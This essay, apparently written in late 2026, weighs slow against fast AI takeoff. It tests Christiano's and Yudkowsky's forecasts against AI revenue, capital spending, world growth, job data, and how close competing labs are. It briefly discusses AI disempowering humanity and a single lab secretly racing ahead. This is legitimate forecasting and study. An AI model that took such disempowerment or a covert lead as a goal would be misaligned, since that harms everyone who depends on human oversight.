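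Around 2023, Christiano proposed using AI companies' income to compare the two views. He expected general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. The fast camp's view implied that they would earn less, but nobody in that camp had said how much less, so Christiano supplied a range from $10 million a year, about what ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion. He treated takeoff as equally likely to begin in any of the six tenfold steps in that range.

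Each step that AI passes without a takeoff removes a sixth of the fast view's possibilities, whereas the slow view expected AI to pass them all. When yearly revenue reaches *R* dollars, the evidence favours slow takeoff by a factor of

6 / (13 − log₁₀ R).

Christiano guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023. That uses up a third of the range and favours slow takeoff by 3 to 2.

Revenue is now more than a hundred times as high. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. Sacra's market-research profile *Anthropic* estimates $80 billion for Anthropic a month earlier. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate of almost $200 billion for the whole generative AI market in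 August.

Christiano thought spending might be a better measure than revenue, because large companies could put AI's output back into their own work. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion of combined capital spending in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026), though not all of that is for AI.

| Yearly amount | Share of the range used up | Factor in favour of slow takeoff |
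|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (Christiano's guess for 2023) | 33% | 1.5 |
| $100 billion | 67% | 3 |
| $130 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 69% | 3.2 |
| $200 billion (all generative AI) | 72% | 3.5 |
| $740 billion (four firms' capital spending) | 81% | 5.3 |
| $1 trillion | 83% | 6 |

The revenue figures are rough because OpenAI counts only its own share of sales made through cloud providers, while Anthropic counts the full price. This hardly affects the result, since reducing the $200 billion by a fifth lowers the factor only from 3.5 to 3.3.

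Updating on revenue alone would lower Christiano's 2018 estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from one in three to about one in eight. Christiano evidently considers other evidence too. In 2026 he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Starting from today's economy, superintelligence that soon would almost certainly be a fast takeoff by his own test.

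Steven Byrnes, who later wrote *Foom & Doom*, objected that Christiano was attributing claims to him that he had not made. Byrnes did not regard language models as early versions of the AI he expected to take off, so his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about what they would earn. He compared this to the conservation of energy, which limits the total energy released when tritium decays but is not considered flawed for failing to predict how quickly it decays. He also found $1 billion unsurprising, because translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry and tourists had used bad machine translation since the 1990s.

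Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed does imply limits on what earlier AI can do. If language models transform the world before Byrnes's kind of AI arrives, takeoff will have been slow. Byrnes therefore had to expect language models to level off before they transformed the world, and Christiano asked at what point they would. Byrnes suggested that they might matter about as much as the internet or the car and then stall. Christiano saw no principled reason why their effect could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

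Byrnes's objection is a good reason to distrust the size of the factor. If the range starts at $10 billion, which would have been reasonable for anyone who knew about the translation industry, the factor for today's market falls from 3.5 to 1.8. But Christiano seems right that revenue is some evidence. He admitted that this kind of evidence could never favour the fast view before takeoff, but it can still count. If one person expects the world to end at noon and another expects it to end at a random time that morning, each hour that passes safely is evidence against the second person's view. If language models earned several trillion dollars a year, Byrnes's plateau would be unlikely.

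Yudkowsky's own remarks from 2021 are a better test than a range someone else chose. He said his model nearly ruled out trillions of dollars of investment in AI, with hundreds of billions going into automated research at a single company.

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion, most of it for computing (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Current sales do not explain spending on this scale. *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, by the economist DeLong, contrasts the $30 billion that customers paid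 for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026 with a $100 billion build-out of chips. The investment boom counts clearly against Yudkowsky's 2021 picture, even though no company is known to have put hundreds of billions into automated research itself.

Christiano's forecast of AI income has done less well. His middle estimate in 2022 was that AI would earn about $1 trillion a year in other fields by the time it doubled the pace of AI research. If METR is right that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, that doubling is near, yet the whole AI market takes in only about a fifth of that amount. AI is speeding up its own development while earning less elsewhere than he expected, which modestly supports the fast-takeoff view.

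### Growth in world output

The fast camp's best economic evidence is the world economy's ordinary growth rate. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects growth of 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). At those rates, world output will have risen by less than 7% in two years. Christiano's test requires output to double in four years before it doubles in one, and doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year.

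American growth looks stronger. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 4.3% for the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. But quarterly figures vary widely and are revised. *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports a first estimate of 3.4% for the same quarter, and growth of only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. The IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3% in 2026 as a whole.

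AI has probably added more to world growth than the total suggests. Lawder's *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the IMF credited strong AI investment with offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East, which had kept oil above $100 a barrel. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* puts the four firms' capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025, so this year's plans add about $330 billion. That increase is only a few tenths of 1% of world output, which is enough to offset part of an oil shock, but growth would have to rise by about sixteen percentage points to meet Christiano's test.

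The IMF forecasts 3.4% world growth for 2027, but it assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, so its forecast is not evidence against a takeoff.

### Large effects in a small part of the economy

The effects are easier to see in particular occupations. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from companies hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

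The timing makes it unlikely that AI explains the whole decline. In April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old, and coding agents that could work alone for hours were years away. Firms may also have hired too many office workers during the pandemic. AI could still explain much of the more recent shortfall, and one would expect a tool that lets existing staff do more to lead to hiring freezes. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, expects AI eventually to augment, downgrade or eliminate about 40% of the world's jobs and called it "a slow moving tsunami".

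The economic effects should appear first in software, since programmers adopted AI early and heavily. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Customers may not want all the extra software. National accounts record what people buy, so most of the change in how programmers work never reaches the output figures.

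Whether these facts amount to a large effect or hardly any depends on whether growth or size seems more important. OpenAI and Anthropic together more than quadrupled their revenue in 2025, yet You and Bye put generative AI at only about a thousandth of the world economy. An industry of that size that tripled every year would equal less than 3% of today's world economy after three years and almost three quarters of it after six. You and Bye give a similar calculation and call it an unreasonable forecast, but it shows why someone watching the growth rate could see a transformation under way years before it appeared in world output.

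Revenue growth has also slowed since the summer. You and Bye put Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue at $105 billion in August, 3.5 times its level at the start of the year. It was near $130 billion by about the end of October, and growth at the pace since August would multiply it by about 2.4 in a year. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, and OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months.

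You and Bye had suggested one reason to expect this. Revenue may have surged because coding agents became good enough to rely on in late 2025, much as ChatGPT had set off an earlier surge, and growth would then slow until AI became good enough for another kind of work. If so, steady improvement in AI can produce jumps in revenue. Falling prices also hide some of the growth in use. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, although customers were using its models more.

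### What a slow takeoff would now require

Suppose OpenAI has its full automated researcher in March 2028, as planned. The four-year doubling that Christiano's test requires can include years that have already passed, but growth in those years was ordinary, so later growth would have to be faster to make up for it.

If output doubled within 2028, slow takeoff would require an earlier doubling between the start of 2024 and the end of 2027. Given growth so far, output would have to rise about 81% in 2027 alone. No economy of any size grows that fast, so if an automated researcher arrived on time and transformed the economy within months, that would settle the test in favor of fast takeoff.

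Christiano's side would do better if the economy took longer to respond. The table counts whole calendar years and assumes that the IMF's forecast for 2027 is correct.

| Year in which output first doubles within the year | Growth needed beforehand for a slow takeoff |
|---|---|
| 2029 | 81% in 2028 |
| 2030 | 37% a year in 2028 and 2029 |
| 2031 | 25% a year from 2028 to 2030 |
| 2032 | 19% a year from 2028 to 2031 |

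Even in the last row, growth has to rise more than fivefold in 2028 and stay at that level. That might be possible if AI could do most office work by then and companies adopted it quickly, but growth would then have to stay below 100% a year for several more years. Slow permitting, factory construction and clinical trials would help keep it below that limit. Yudkowsky cited such obstacles in 2021 as a reason to expect little growth before the end, but if AI stays under human control, they could also prolong the aftermath enough for Christiano to win.

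Davidson guessed in 2023 that businesses would need about ten years to put full automation to use, which also suggests a longer aftermath. But he expected AI itself to far surpass human ability in less than a year. If he is right about both, output could double over four years well after superintelligence arrived. Christiano's side would then win the test, even though the economy had been ordinary at the moment that mattered most to Yudkowsky. A test based on output works well only if AI ability and output rise together, which seems less likely as the dates for automated research get closer.

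Revenue suggests the same. If the whole generative AI market tripled every year from $200 billion, it would reach about $900 billion by March 2028. Davidson gave only a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the economy, which is far more than $900 billion. If OpenAI meets its second target and a takeoff follows quickly, the outcome Davidson thought unlikely will have happened, and Yudkowsky's prediction about the economy will have been largely right.

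### How close the competitors are

No project has pulled far ahead with the models it sells. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, and the lead in revenue recently changed hands. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's sales were running at only $1 billion a year. Early in 2026, Epoch AI calculated that they were growing about tenfold a year, against 3.4-fold for OpenAI, and projected that Anthropic might overtake OpenAI in the middle of the year, which it did. In the third quarter Anthropic took in $17 billion, while The Information reported $10 billion for OpenAI in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic's accounting exaggerates the gap, but the company had been far behind and at least caught up within two years.

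OpenAI's research intern has not yet given the company a visible advantage. By the end of November, almost three months after the announcement, OpenAI's revenue was about 20% below its own expectations, partly because early testers disliked GPT-6.2. Google's new Neon model was also gaining users. Three months is too short to tell whether automated research will help OpenAI commercially, and a company can do good research without making good products. So far, no company has resembled Hanson's hypothetical UberTool, which uses its improving tools to enter one industry after another.

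The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which names GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the strongest open model.

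These gaps support Hanson's 2008 argument that leaders find it hard to keep an advantage when information leaks, and publishing a model's weights is an extreme case of such a leak. The commercial gap is much wider, however, and it matters because revenue pays for the chips that later progress depends on. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

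A gap of a few months also matters more when progress is faster. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model three months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's. During a takeoff that packs five years of progress into one, a three-month gap would equal fifteen months of progress at the old rate, and at twenty times the normal pace it would equal five years. Followers could stay as many months behind as they are today while falling very far behind in ability. Whether one project gets far ahead therefore depends partly on how fast takeoff is, and today's close race is weak evidence about a race during a fast takeoff.

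### Whether secrecy could widen the gap

Comparisons of public models also leave out models that companies are still using only internally. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before selling it, an open model that matches it three months after its release is six months behind the laboratory. All the leading companies can do this, so it widens the gap between them and other developers more than the gaps among them.

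If one company's AI started to find much better training methods, and the company used the improved AI only to find more, competitors could not study the resulting models or train on their answers. Fewer employees would also understand the methods well enough to take them to another firm. By Hanson's own reasoning about leaks, the company's lead should then grow. Most of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025 expected more secrecy of this kind, so it is not a remote possibility.

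Money limits how long a company could keep its best models to itself. Anthropic's spending commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and it made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so it can't easily stop selling its best models. But a short period of secrecy looks affordable. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a person familiar with its finances whom Forlini cites, and it expects to use up $45 billion this year. Even if it gave up all its revenue and saved nothing by not serving customers, the money would last more than a year. Commercial pressure would therefore prevent a company from running a secret project for a decade, but a takeoff could still happen in secret if it took only months.

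The supply of chips is a stronger reason to doubt that one company could pull far ahead of the others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. Even taking every AI chip on Earth would therefore have increased OpenAI's compute at most about tenfold, far less than the ten-thousandfold gain in Yudkowsky's 2008 example. Unless OpenAI took their chips, its competitors would also have had plenty of compute to make the same discoveries.

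A company could make up for a shortage of chips with better algorithms that its competitors lacked. If it had a tenth of the world's compute and a secret method that made training a hundred times as efficient, it would have the equivalent of ten times the world's present compute. Christiano predicted in 2022 that no single idea would produce a gain that large, and nobody outside the laboratories has seen one that does. At Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, a hundredfold gain takes a little over three years. Automated research might shorten that to one year. If competitors automated their own research only a few months after the leader, the leader would then have a large but brief advantage.
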